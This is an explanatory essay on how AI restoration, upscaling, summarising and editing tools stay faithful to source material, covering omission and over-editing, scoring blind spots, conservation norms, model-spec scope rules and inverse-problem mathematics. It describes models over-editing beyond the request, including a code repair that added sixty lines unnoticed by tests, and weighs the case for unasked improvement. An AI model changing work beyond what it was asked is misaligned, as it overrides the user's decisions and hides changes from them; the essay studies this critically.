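# Faithfulness when AI models restore, upscale, summarise or edit other people's work

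## What counts as faithful when a model works on someone else's material

People often ask AI models to sharpen a photograph, condense a long document or repair a computer program. The output is faithful if it keeps what the original material supports and changes only what the request permits. Many outputs fail to do this. An enlarged portrait can show a different person's face, and a summary can leave out the condition attached to a promise. These faults are easy to overlook because the output looks finished, and finding them requires comparing it with the original piece by piece.

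### The tasks and their parts

Restoring reverses damage. For example, a photographer may want to recover fine detail in a picture that a lens flaw or noise-removal software has slightly softened. *Controllable blind deblurring with diffusion models* (Si Salah, Cribelier and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for this task.

Upscaling makes a small picture larger and more detailed. Move the Needle's *The face AI couldn't bring back* (2026) describes a writer's attempt to see a grandmother more clearly in a group photograph, probably taken in the late 1920s. Her face is small and vague in the original. The AI version appeared to show more detail, but the face did not look like hers.

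Condensing shortens a text. Hospitals have begun to use language models to draft summaries of patients' stays from staff notes. Editing changes one thing and keeps the rest. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports on Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition and says that AI editing smoothed away its visible signs in a workplace photograph. BBC Wales tested several AI tools and found that they also removed visible differences from pictures of people.

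The original is the work or scene as it was before damage, compression, downscaling or editing. In the example of the grandmother's photograph, it is the woman's actual face. The input is what the model receives, in this case a scan in which her face covers very few pixels. The request is the instruction that comes with the input, and the output is what the model returns. A reference is a true original or known correct answer that testers withhold from the model and use to score its output. The family has no reference for this picture, only other photographs and their memories.

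Researchers can test faithfulness by degrading an original themselves and comparing the model's output with it. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, shrank 90 sharp photographs from 512 by 512 pixels to 128 by 128, ran six upscaling models on the small versions and compared the results with the originals. The known process that turns an original into an input, such as averaging pixels or sampling a scan, is called the forward model. The part of the original that leaves no trace in the input is called the null space, and a model can only guess at it. Documents are usually an easier case because the model receives the author's complete work.

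A model's output can be faithful to its source and still be false. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. This is correct about the world but contradicts the passage. For Liu and colleagues, the task determines which standard applies. An answer to an open question is judged against facts about the world, while a summary is judged against its source document. A faithful summary of a mistaken article therefore repeats the mistake, unless the request asks for corrections.

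### Kinds of unfaithful change

A model can go wrong by adding, altering or omitting material. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) used the same three categories, calling them insertion, substitution and deletion, to grade sentences that people or software had simplified. Hallucination usually means plausible content that the input does not support or the original contradicts, so it covers additions and many alterations. But Ryou and colleagues also use the word for the loss of real detail from a picture, which most writers on summaries would call an omission.

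Suppose a model receives this invented notice:

The library is open from nine to one on Saturdays. Last winter the roof leaked, and volunteers moved 400 books to the school. The council will pay for the repair if work begins before June.

| Fault | Request | Part of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Shorten the notice | "Volunteers moved 400 books to the school gym." |
| Alteration | Shorten the notice | "Volunteers moved 4,000 books to the school." |
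| Omission | Shorten the notice | "The council will pay for the repair." |
| Over-editing | Change the closing time to two | "Following a roof leak last winter, volunteers relocated 400 books to the school." |
| Under-editing | Change the closing time to two | "... opens at nine and closes at two, four hours in all." |

Over-editing means changing more than the request and its necessary consequences require, and under-editing means leaving out a change that the request requires. The new closing time makes the Saturday opening five hours long, so "four" has to become "five" even though nobody asked for that change. Image edits also have necessary consequences, such as a matching shadow or reflection. *MTEdit* (2026) instructs its judge model, an AI model that scores another model's output, to accept these as part of a requested edit but not to assume that unrelated changes are permitted.

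The second and third sentences of the notice are protected content because a request about the closing time doesn't permit changes to them. The over-edited sentence in the table doesn't misstate anything, but the edit is still a fault because the author had chosen other words and now has to reread the whole notice to find what else changed.

Excess edit distance is one measure of over-editing. It is the size of the model's edit minus the size of the smallest known edit that would have been enough. If correcting the library's hours takes two changed words and the model changes ten, the excess is eight. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) applies a version of this measure to repairs of program code.

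A model can avoid unwanted changes and still fail at the task, for example by returning its input untouched. The scoring instructions in *Generative Visual Chain-of-Thought for Image Editing* (2026) account for this with two separate marks out of ten. An unchanged picture gets 0 for carrying out the edit and 9 or 10 for restraint.

### What the input leaves to the model

An upscaling model must add detail that is missing from the image it receives. Shrinking a picture from 512 pixels a side to 128 leaves one pixel for every sixteen, and a model enlarging it again has to fill in the rest. A rule against all additions would therefore forbid upscaling. Restoring a mildly blurred photograph raises the same problem to a lesser degree.

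Researchers disagree about what to count against the model. Ren and colleagues apply two tests in *Hallucination Score* (2025). Detail in the output is a hallucination if no realistic loss of quality could turn it back into the input. Detail that differs from the reference counts only to the degree that a viewer would recognise it as wrong, so an invented texture that nobody notices is acceptable. Ryou and colleagues are stricter and count any content that the reference does not support. The lenient rule seems good enough for a holiday snapshot, but it is a poor rule for a medical scan, where errors that look natural are the most likely to mislead the doctor.

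When a model edits a text, it has the whole original and should keep most of it. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, examined 482 edits with known correct results, some to short documents and some to faulty Python and JavaScript functions. Copying whole lines from the input would have produced between 74% and 98% of the correct output, depending on the collection, so differences in that portion are hard to justify.

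Summarising, by contrast, requires leaving material out. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with a clinician's summary of the same stay. It found that 63.5% of the sentences supported no claim in the summary, and that the summaries directly stated only 5.9% of all the sentences. The labels are rough, since the model agreed only moderately with two clinicians who labelled a sample by hand, but the clinicians who wrote the summaries had evidently left out most of the record.

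A missing sentence is therefore a fault only if its content was important enough to belong in the summary and the summary does not cover it. Lin and colleagues build both conditions into their method. Such omissions are common. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. The gap was smaller in an evaluation of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, where 47% contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

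The number of missing words is a poor measure of the harm. Devaraj and colleagues describe a simplified licence text that lost only the phrase "in the Modified Version". Without it, the sentence appears to let readers add cover texts to the unmodified version too, which the licence implicitly forbids. Another simplified sentence dropped two song titles from a remark about a singer's records but kept the main idea.

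### How the models work

Some image models learn to predict an average. Training gives them degraded pictures and penalises the difference between each output pixel and the reference, often by squaring it. Suppose that, given the input, a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). With squared differences, predicting black gives a penalty of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. Predicting mid-grey (0.5) always gives a penalty of 0.25. The model therefore learns to predict grey, and doing this across a whole picture produces blur.

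Generative image models instead produce a sample, one of the many plausible pictures. A diffusion model, the type that Si Salah and colleagues use, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a clean image, using the degraded picture as a guide. The uncertain pixel now comes out black or white, and is wrong half the time. Sampling makes the newer models' output look much better, but it also leads them to invent detail. *Hallucination Score* points out that a blurry output can be poor in quality yet free of hallucination.

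As Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, adds it, and repeats the process with the longer text. To correct a single line in a document, a model usually writes the entire document out again in this way. Nothing in the process keeps the other lines fixed, and Liu notes that the model can change passages it should have left alone.

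After a model has learned from large collections of text or pictures, developers train it further, mostly by three methods. One of these, supervised fine-tuning, uses examples of the desired output, such as faulty functions paired with good repairs. The model learns to imitate the examples, including anything they wrongly add or leave out.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs in which a person or a judge model has marked one as better. Training makes outputs like the preferred one more likely, so if the judgements favour polish over accuracy, the model's outputs will too.

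In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and learns to score higher. The reward can come from a program, such as one that runs tests, or from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences.

Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook, that training on examples teaches a model form, training on preferences teaches it taste, and training on rewards teaches it judgment, provided a program can check the answer. Any of the three can teach faithfulness if the examples, preferences or rewards reflect it, but they often do not. Good examples are surprisingly hard to find. In one collection of news sentences simplified by professionals, Devaraj and colleagues found that 42.9% of the test pairs had lost the main idea of the source sentence. Some of these losses may not be real, because software matched the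 pairs and the missing idea could be in a neighbouring sentence.

### Why ordinary quality scores miss these faults

Image scores measure either distortion, which is how far an output is from the reference, or perceptual quality, which is how natural the output looks, whether or not it is right. Si Salah and colleagues ran six restoration models on blurred pictures of city scenes and scored the results with three common measures of perceptual quality that don't use a reference. Three of the models scored higher than the sharp originals on all three measures. The top scorer was one of two versions the researchers had built themselves, and they judged its textures less accurate than the other version's.

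Measures of distortion compare the output with the reference, but they can still give misleading scores because they add up differences without accounting for what those differences mean. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of this kind, compares pixel values. Ryou and colleagues show a case in which this ratio is higher for an upscaled picture where a building has become a rock formation. They asked 200 people to rate the hallucinations in 540 upscaled pictures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the peak signal-to-noise ratio correlated with the ratings at 0.16, and MUSIQ, a widely used measure of perceptual quality, at about zero.

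Text has the same problem. Devaraj and colleagues found in 2022 that the usual quality score for simplified text correlated poorly with factual accuracy. Measures of similarity in meaning detected deletions but missed insertions and substitutions. The risk remains with newer, more fluent models. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites evidence that smoothly written AI summaries can sway readers' decisions, and that summaries of scientific studies often drop the details that limit a finding's scope. For code, the tempting score is the pass rate on tests, but Zhu and colleagues report a case where a model responded to a one-line bug with sixty new lines and the pass rate did not reflect the difference.

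Omissions are the hardest to catch for someone who checks only the output. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can contain only supported statements and still leave out a decision, qualification, quantity or condition that the meaning depends on. Because a missing fact leaves no phrase to verify, a checker has to start with the source and decide which of its facts belonged in the summary, and careful readers can disagree about that.

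## How much change a request permits

A person who asks for a sharper photograph or a cleaner paragraph rarely lists what must stay the same, so the model and anyone who judges its output have to infer it. Architects, historians and copyeditors had the same problem long before AI, and their professions settled on rules for it.

### Rules from restoration and editing

An international congress of architects and conservation specialists adopted the Venice Charter in May 1964. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS) still lists it first among its guiding documents, *Charters and doctrinal texts*. Under Article 9, restorers must work from original material and authentic documents, and restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins". The charter allows unavoidable work beyond that point if people can tell it from the original building. For example, a roof may need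 a new beam where no record of the old one survives. Under Article 12, replacements for missing parts must also be distinguishable from the original, while suiting the whole. Article 11 protects the contributions of later periods, so restorers shouldn't remove a baroque altar from a Gothic church merely to make the style uniform.

Historians who publish ancient inscriptions have a related difficulty, because their readers see a printed text and not the damaged stone. In 1931 specialists meeting in Leiden agreed on a common set of signs, now called the Leiden Conventions, to separate what survives from what an editor has supplied. An editor might print an invented Roman epitaph like this:

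> D(is) M(anibus)
> Iul[iae S]evẹrae
> vixit ann(is) XX[---]

In English: "To the spirits of the departed. For Julia Severa. She lived twenty ... years."

| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Round brackets, as in D(is) | The stone has only the abbreviation D, and the editor has written the word out |
| Square brackets around letters | The letters are gone, and the editor has supplied them |
| A dot under a letter | The letter is damaged and, out of context, could be a different one |
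| Dashes in square brackets | Text of unknown length is gone, and the editor has not tried to supply it |

The editor restores the name because a familiar Roman name fits the gap and the letters around it. Nothing similar indicates the woman's age, so the editor leaves that gap open. Other signs mark where the editor has corrected the stonecutter's spelling or struck out a letter carved twice, so readers can still see even obvious mistakes on the stone.

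These conventions allow bolder guesses than the Venice Charter does. This makes sense because a mason's wrong guess becomes part of the wall, while a wrong guess in a book leaves the stone unchanged and can be rejected by the next editor.

A copyeditor usually has the complete text and an author who can answer questions. The copyeditor normally fixes spelling, grammar and inconsistencies but doesn't rewrite a sentence just because they would have worded it differently. Publishers often specify light, medium or heavy editing, so how much the copyeditor may change varies from job to job. Tracked changes let the author see and reverse each correction. When the right correction depends on what the author meant, the copyeditor writes a query in the margin. If a manuscript mentions twelve delegates but names eleven, for example, only the author knows whether the number or the list is wrong.

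### Ranked guesses instead of one finished text

An AI model can also present its restorations as guesses. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2025) describes Aeneas, a Google DeepMind model for damaged Latin inscriptions. The researchers trained it on about 176,000 inscriptions. A historian enters the surviving text, marks the gaps and can add a photograph. Aeneas returns a ranked list of possible restorations, estimates of where and when the text was carved, and similar inscriptions, which historians call parallels. The historian can check a suggested phrase against these before accepting it.

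To test restoration, the researchers hid stretches of text and checked whether Aeneas's twenty highest-ranked suggestions included the missing words. The suggestions included them 73% of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, and 58% of the time when the model wasn't given the length of the gap. A tool that printed only its first choice would be wrong more often, and readers couldn't tell from the finished text which words were wrong.

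The researchers also asked 23 historians to restore, date and place inscriptions with and without the model's help. The historians found the parallels a useful starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence in the main tasks rose by 44%. Historians working with Aeneas also restored text and identified the Roman province it came from more accurately than either the historians or the model alone, which makes their added confidence less worrying. These specialists knew how to reject a bad suggestion. A list of candidates may help less when the person choosing cannot judge between them.

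### What AI developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

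*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new text, quotes the passage that most directly addresses how far a model may go in working out what someone wants. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgment for the user's. OpenAI's solution is for the model to raise the consideration and leave the decision to the user, for example when the user might later regret sending an angry email. By the same reasoning, a model asked to correct the spelling in that email could mention its tone but should not soften it.

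An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives more practical detail. OpenAI has since replaced it, though Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 edition requires a model working on its own to stay within a scope that it and the user both understand, even if exceeding that scope seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would produce a much better result, the model should say so and seek approval. In one example, a user asks the model to fix a memory leak, a fault in which a program fails to release memory it has finished using. In the approved response, the model adds the missing release instruction to the function and reports the change.

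The 2025 text also separates actions that a request makes logically necessary from those it does not clearly imply. The model should take the necessary actions without asking and tell the user, but it should ask before taking the others. In the library notice from the previous section, the model can correct the total number of hours and say so, but it would need permission to reword the sentence about the leaking roof.

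Whether a model should ask a question depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with the nuisance of asking. OpenAI notes that constant requests for confirmation could teach people to approve everything automatically. In one example, a developer asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with nothing but code in the reply. The model makes a reasonable assumption about where the code will run, rather than asking, and records it in a comment at the top.

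In another example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The approved response explains that the label is hard to read and asks for the name of the medicine. OpenAI counts both a flat refusal and a reply that the pill looks like ibuprofen as violations. This is much the same rule as the Venice Charter's, except that the model should also ask for the evidence it lacks.

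OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what a model should weigh to limit side effects, meaning consequences beyond the goal the user set: avoiding irreversible actions and bad surprises, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, and preferring approaches that someone can reverse. The model has to balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. Until October 2026 this guidance was a "root" rule, which users could not override. Mowshowitz reports, with regret, that it is now a user-level rule, which users can set aside by explicit instruction. The lower level seems right for editing, because the owner of a document should be able to let a model rewrite any part of it.

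The new Spec also gives context more weight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can follow people's preferences, and has added a section on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. A user who has welcomed thorough rewrites before may well want another. But Mowshowitz says the new guidance also warns against overgeneralising from context or letting it override the details of a request. If the same user now asks only for spelling corrections, the model should correct only the spelling.

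Anthropic takes a similar position in more general terms in *Claude's Constitution*, a long document on the values and behaviour it wants from its model, Claude. The company describes the document as a crucial part of training (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards while respecting their right to make their own decisions. Claude's professional standards should include staying within the scope of what someone has asked and authorised, and pointing out a course of action that seems mistaken. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste time, Claude should look for ways to ask its question and keep working, or to make its choices clear and reversible.

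A model following either document would therefore report an unrelated bug it found during a repair and normally let the programmer decide whether to fix it. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

### The case for improving unasked

People usually ask for an edit because they want the work to be better, and they may mention only one fault because it is the only one they noticed. Suppose a researcher asks a model to correct the commas in a grant application, and the figures in the budget don't add up to the stated total. If the model corrects only the commas, it leaves in place an error it has noticed, and the funder could reject the application because of it. The model may be the last reader before the deadline. Asking questions is also a burden on the user, because someone who wanted to save ten minutes won't want to answer fifteen queries.

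Many programmers go further and hold that anyone who changes code should also tidy it. Robert C. Martin popularised this in *Clean Code* (2008) as the Boy Scout Rule, which says to leave the code cleaner than you found it. Untidy code slows down later changes, and teams seldom set aside time to clean it up. The person who has just worked out what a confusing function does is also in the best position to simplify it. A model that always made the smallest repair could, over hundreds of repairs, leave a program that passes its tests but is hard to follow.

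This is a good argument for looking beyond the literal request, but a weaker one for making extra changes without permission. The model can report the budget error in one sentence, but correcting it would require knowing which figure is wrong. Martin's rule is for programmers who share responsibility for the code and can explain their changes to colleagues. Martin Fowler, who also advocates regular tidying, advises programmers to keep tidying separate from changes to what the program does, which makes both easier to check. A model can do the same by making the repair and offering the clean-up as a second edit.

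Some requests are broad. "Make this better" permits new wording, and a team's standing instruction to tidy code permits tidying. A model that fixed only the commas in response to "make this better" would be under-editing.

### A test for preserving or improving

The professional rules and the developers' documents suggest five questions:

1. What did the person ask for, taking the words together with their evident purpose?
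2. What other changes does the request make necessary?
3. Which content does the request give no permission to change?
4. Would someone notice a wrong change, and could they undo it?
5. Can the model mark its guesses, or offer several?

The first three questions are usually enough to decide how much to change in a text edit, where the model has everything the author wrote. Some researchers write the answers into a contract for each edit that lists the required and protected content. The last two questions matter more when the input is incomplete and the model has to guess.

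The family wants to see the grandmother in the 1920s photograph more clearly. Enlarging her face will require the model to invent detail, but it must preserve her likeness, since a sharp picture of another woman would defeat the purpose. Relatives who knew her can spot a wrong face, but their grandchildren probably can't, and in time the new picture may be the one everyone shares. The model can reasonably invent the texture of a wall behind her, but it should leave her face soft or supply a reconstructed face as a separate, labelled picture, preferably with other versions that fit the scan equally well. In either case, the family should keep the original scan.

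Sharpening a licence plate requires more restraint. The investigator wants to know which characters were on the plate, so the model must not change any of them. It can still make some inferences. Standard British plates issued since 2001 have two letters, two digits and then three letters, so a third character that could be an S or a 5 must be a 5. But the format doesn't settle whether the final letter is O, D or G. If another of the last three letters could be V, W or Y, nine plates fit the image, and a single sharpened picture would show only one of them. If it showed the wrong plate, nobody could tell from the picture, and the police might question the wrong driver before anyone discovered the error. The model should list all nine plates or mark the two letters as unread, as an editor would with a damaged inscription. Courts also have their own rules for enhanced video.

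With a cover letter, how much the model may change depends more on the request. If the applicant asks for grammar corrections, the model should leave the phrasing alone, even where it is a little stiff. If the applicant asks for a stronger letter, the model can change the phrasing but not the facts. "Helped run a team" must not become "led a team". The applicant can undo that change before sending the letter but may not notice it, because it is flattering and reads well. An employer might notice it at the interview. Where a figure would strengthen a claim, the model can leave a marked blank for the applicant to fill in. If the letter names one company in the greeting and another in the last paragraph, the model should ask which is right, unless it can tell from a job advertisement in the input.

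## Why recovering lost detail means guessing

The blurred licence plate in the previous section matched nine registrations, and sharpening could not reveal which was right. Restoration and upscaling often leave this kind of ambiguity. Both are inverse problems, in which the solver works back from a result to its cause. The mathematics of these problems shows which details the input determines, and why a model has to either blur or invent the rest.

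### Many originals fit one input

Researchers usually describe an input with one equation:

*y* = *Ax* + *e*

Here *x* is the original as a list of pixel values, *A* is the forward model, *y* is the input, and *e* is noise, such as a camera sensor's random errors. If someone shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, *A* replaces each block of sixteen pixels with their average. A model that enlarges the picture has to produce sixteen values from each known one. If the known value is 100, any sixteen values that add up to 1,600 will fit.

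The null space consists of every change to the original that *A* turns into zero. If *A* averages each block of pixels, making one pixel in a block brighter by 10 and another darker by 10 is such a change, because the average stays the same. For any change *z* in the null space, *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* = *Ax*, so a noiseless input is compatible with the true original *x* and with every *x* + *z*. When there is noise, the compatible originals also include those whose noiseless inputs would differ from *y* by no more than the noise could explain.

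Most of these candidates would look like random speckle. Training teaches a model which pictures are realistic, so it can rule out the speckle and fill a patch of blue sky with more blue, which is usually correct. Choosing correctly is harder when several realistic originals remain.

### Blur and invention in two pixels

Suppose a picture has two pixels and is equally likely to be (50, 150) or (150, 50). The input records only the mean of the two pixels, which is 100 in both cases. The two originals differ only in the null space, so a model cannot tell from the input which one is correct. The table gives the squared error, averaged over the two pixels, for three possible outputs.

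| Output | Error if the original is (50, 150) | Error if the original is (150, 50) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 100) | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| (50, 150) | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| (75, 125) | 625 | 5,625 | 3,125 |

The flat grey output has the lowest average error, even though it is certainly not the original. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) derives the same result for whole pictures. With unlimited training data, the best output under squared error is the average of all realistic pictures that shrink to the input, weighted by how common each one is. Where those pictures differ, as they do in hair or foliage, the average is blurred. A better network design can't remove this blur, because the blurred picture scores best on the training objective.

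A sharp output has twice the mean squared error of the average image. The original differs from the average by 50 at each pixel, which contributes 50², or 2,500, to the error. The sharp output also differs from the average by 50, which adds another 2,500 because the model has no access to the original and so can't match its choice to it.

Always choosing the most probable original has a different drawback. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, tried this rule on noisy pictures of handwritten digits, using a collection of 54,000 digits and 5,400 blank images. The blanks are identical, so a blank is far more probable than any particular drawing of a digit. As the noise increased, the rule returned blanks more often. In a photograph, the same rule would tend to replace unusual features with common ones.

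### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli proved that any restoration task where the input doesn't determine the original involves a tradeoff between a blurry but more accurate result and a natural-looking one with more errors.

Their proof depends on defining perceptual quality as how closely the whole range of a model's outputs matches the whole range of real pictures. This corresponds to a test in which an ideal observer sees one picture and has to say whether it is real or a model's output. If perceptual quality is perfect, the observer can do no better than guess. A program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would therefore get a perfect score.

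Each level of distortion has a best possible perceptual quality, and these limits form a boundary that no method can cross. A model on the boundary usually can't reduce distortion without making its output look less natural, or vice versa. This tradeoff exists for every measure of distortion, although Blau and Michaeli found it milder for measures that capture similarity of content than for those that compare pixels. It is most severe at the extremes, where, for example, a model that is already very accurate has to lose a lot of naturalness to become slightly more accurate.

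A model can achieve perfect perceptual quality with at most twice the lowest possible squared error, which lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio by at most 3 decibels. One way is to pick at random among the compatible originals, each in proportion to its probability. This method always has exactly twice the minimum error, as in the two-pixel example, but in some tasks another method can achieve the same quality with less error.

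Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, later worked out the exact shape of the boundary for squared error. They measured perceptual quality by how far one would have to shift the outputs to turn them into a collection of real pictures. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*D*(*P*) = *D*₀ + (*P*₀ − *P*)²

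*P* is the distance between the outputs and real pictures, and *D*(*P*) is the lowest distortion possible at that distance. *D*₀ and *P*₀ are the distortion and distance of the averaged, blurry output. The formula applies when *P* is at most *P*₀. In the two-pixel example, *D*₀ is 2,500 and *P*₀ is 50. At perfect perceptual quality, *P* is 0 and the distortion is 5,000. Halfway along, *P* is 25 and the distortion is 3,125, which matches the faint edge in the last row of the table. A developer can therefore choose how much accuracy to give up for a sharper picture.

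Blau and Michaeli also plotted sixteen upscaling methods by distortion and perceptual quality. None did very well on both, and among the best methods, those that did better on one measure did worse on the other. A method far from the theorem's limit can improve on both, so the theorem doesn't explain every bad result.

### A sharp face that fits its input

PULSE, an upscaling method that Menon and colleagues built at Duke University, picks one sharp original for a low-resolution face. It searches the possible outputs of StyleGAN, an image generator trained on photographs of faces, for a face that shrinks back to the input. In one test it enlarged faces from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for every pixel it received. In a smaller test with eightfold enlargement, forty people rated its faces 3.60 out of 5 for quality and the real photographs 3.74.

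In June 2020 a user posted a sharp picture of a white man that PULSE had produced from a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reports that Robert Osazuwa Ness, a research engineer, ran the program himself and saw the same problem. Pixelated pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu also came out as white women.

PULSE tests its output only by shrinking it and comparing the result with the input, so the wrong person's face can pass. The first public version could also return a face that had failed this test, so the Obama picture isn't conclusive by itself. But Menon and colleagues show several faces that look like different people and all shrink to the same small image, and at most one of them can be right. Only people who already knew Obama's face could recognise him in the pixelated portrait, and PULSE had no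 information about his face beyond that portrait.

Researchers then argued over how far the training data explained the bias. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected their posts. Yann LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, blamed the data, because most of the faces in StyleGAN's training set were white. If the same system were trained on photographs from Senegal, he wrote, everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on fairness in AI, replied that harms can't be reduced to bias in datasets. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that even with data on every American, training on average error would make almost everyone look white, while training on median error might make more people look Black. LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause of bias, but he maintained that it was the main one in modern systems.

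Some evidence pointed to PULSE's search method. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model but started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama. The generator could therefore produce such faces, even though PULSE had not returned one.

Menon and colleagues ran their own tests and attributed the bias mostly to the generator. Neither changing the search region nor trying many random starting points seemed to reduce it. In a more balanced collection, PULSE found a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 90% of Latino people, and the researchers judged these differences too small to be the main cause of the bias. But they noted that these figures measure only whether PULSE found a match, not how varied the matches were. They also cited an analysis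 in which 73% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10% were Black. This is compatible with Klingemann's result if other faces exist in the generator but are much rarer.

The data and the method probably both contributed. Suppose that 80% of the faces a generator can produce for some input are white and 20% are Black. A program that always returns the more probable race will return a white face every time, which makes the imbalance worse. A program that samples at random will return a Black face about one time in five, and one that shows ten samples will usually include both, so the user can see that the input is ambiguous. More balanced training data would change the proportions, which would reduce the systematic error, but it would not reveal whose face was in the original.

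### The uncertainty-perception tradeoff

How far someone can rely on a restored picture depends on how predictable its errors are as well as their average size, because errors that follow a known pattern are easier to allow for. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how unpredictable a model's errors are once the input is known. They measured this with entropy power, a quantity from information theory that equals the variance when a single error follows a bell curve. The inherent uncertainty of a task is the entropy power of the original given the input, which is zero if the input determines the original completely.

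Suppose a picture is represented by a single number, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the input is that number plus noise that also has a variance of 1. Even when the input is known, the original still has a variance of 0.5, which is the inherent uncertainty. A model that returns the average of the possible originals has an error variance of 0.5. To look perfectly natural, its outputs would have to vary as much as the possible originals do, which adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.

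Cohen and colleagues proved that perfect perceptual quality always requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem. Their standard for perceptual quality is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's, because it requires the outputs to match the possible originals for each input separately. They proved the result for one standard way of measuring how closely the two match, and expect it to hold for others. Below perfect quality, the minimum uncertainty rises gradually as the outputs become more natural, but in pictures with many pixels even a small improvement in naturalness can add a lot of uncertainty.

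In experiments on upscaling and on filling in missing parts of pictures, no model tested combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. The experiments measured uncertainty using an upper limit on entropy, calculated from how the errors at different pixels vary together, because the entropy of a whole picture is very hard to estimate. The results agree with the theorem but test it only indirectly. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a field of misplaced grass can add more to it than one wrong digit on a road sign, even though the digit matters more.

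### When a model can transfer a false detail

The tradeoffs concern averages over many pictures, but a doctor or an investigator is more likely to ask about one particular detail. In *The troublesome kernel*, Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) studied how details that were not in the original get into a picture. "Kernel" is another name for the null space.

Suppose two aerial photographs are identical except that one contains a small shed, and shrinking them makes the shed almost invisible. A model that perfectly restores the photograph with the shed must draw a shed when given its small version. The other photograph's small version is nearly the same, so the model will probably draw a shed there too. Likewise, in the two-pixel example, a model that always gets (50, 150) right must always get (150, 50) wrong.

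In the *SIAM Review* version, Gottschling and colleagues also show that a model that restores two or more pictures too well can either hallucinate or become unstable. To restore both aerial photographs correctly, the model would have to add or remove the shed in response to a tiny difference in the input, so a little noise could also make it add or remove the shed. They prove that such failures, where they occur, are not rare, and that standard training may encourage them.

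*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) turns this into limits that researchers can calculate. Most of its results apply to models whose outputs are both realistic and consistent. An output is consistent if passing it through the forward model reproduces the input to within the noise. Enforcing consistency removes only the errors that can be detected from the input.

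A consistent model can transfer a false detail only if the detail barely changes the input. If noise can shift an input by at most ε, adding the detail to the original must shift the noiseless input by no more than 2ε. With a larger shift, the originals with and without the detail could never produce the same noisy input.

The possible size of a false detail depends on the feasible set, Iagaru and colleagues' term for all the realistic originals that fit the input. The set's diameter is the distance between the two members that differ most. The true original and any realistic output that fits the input are both in the set, so they can't differ by more than its diameter.

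The worst-case error also has a lower limit. No output can be closer than half the diameter to both of the members that differ most, just as nobody can stand less than five miles from both of two towns that are ten miles apart. If the true original is the more distant member, the output is wrong by at least half the diameter. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that false details below this size are inevitable. In the two-pixel example, the diameter is 100 grey levels per pixel. The grey output is 50 away from both originals, which is the smallest possible worst-case error, but it isn't realistic. A realistic output is either correct or wrong by the full 100.

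This lower limit doesn't depend on the model's design, and adding noise during training doesn't remove it. A better measurement, such as a larger photograph or one from a less noisy sensor, can lower it. The theorem about inevitable details covers models whose output hardly changes with noise, and consistent models whose outputs for one input are all similar. A consistent model that returns widely differing candidates can fall outside the theorem. This is a mathematical argument for showing several restorations, though any of them can still be wrong.

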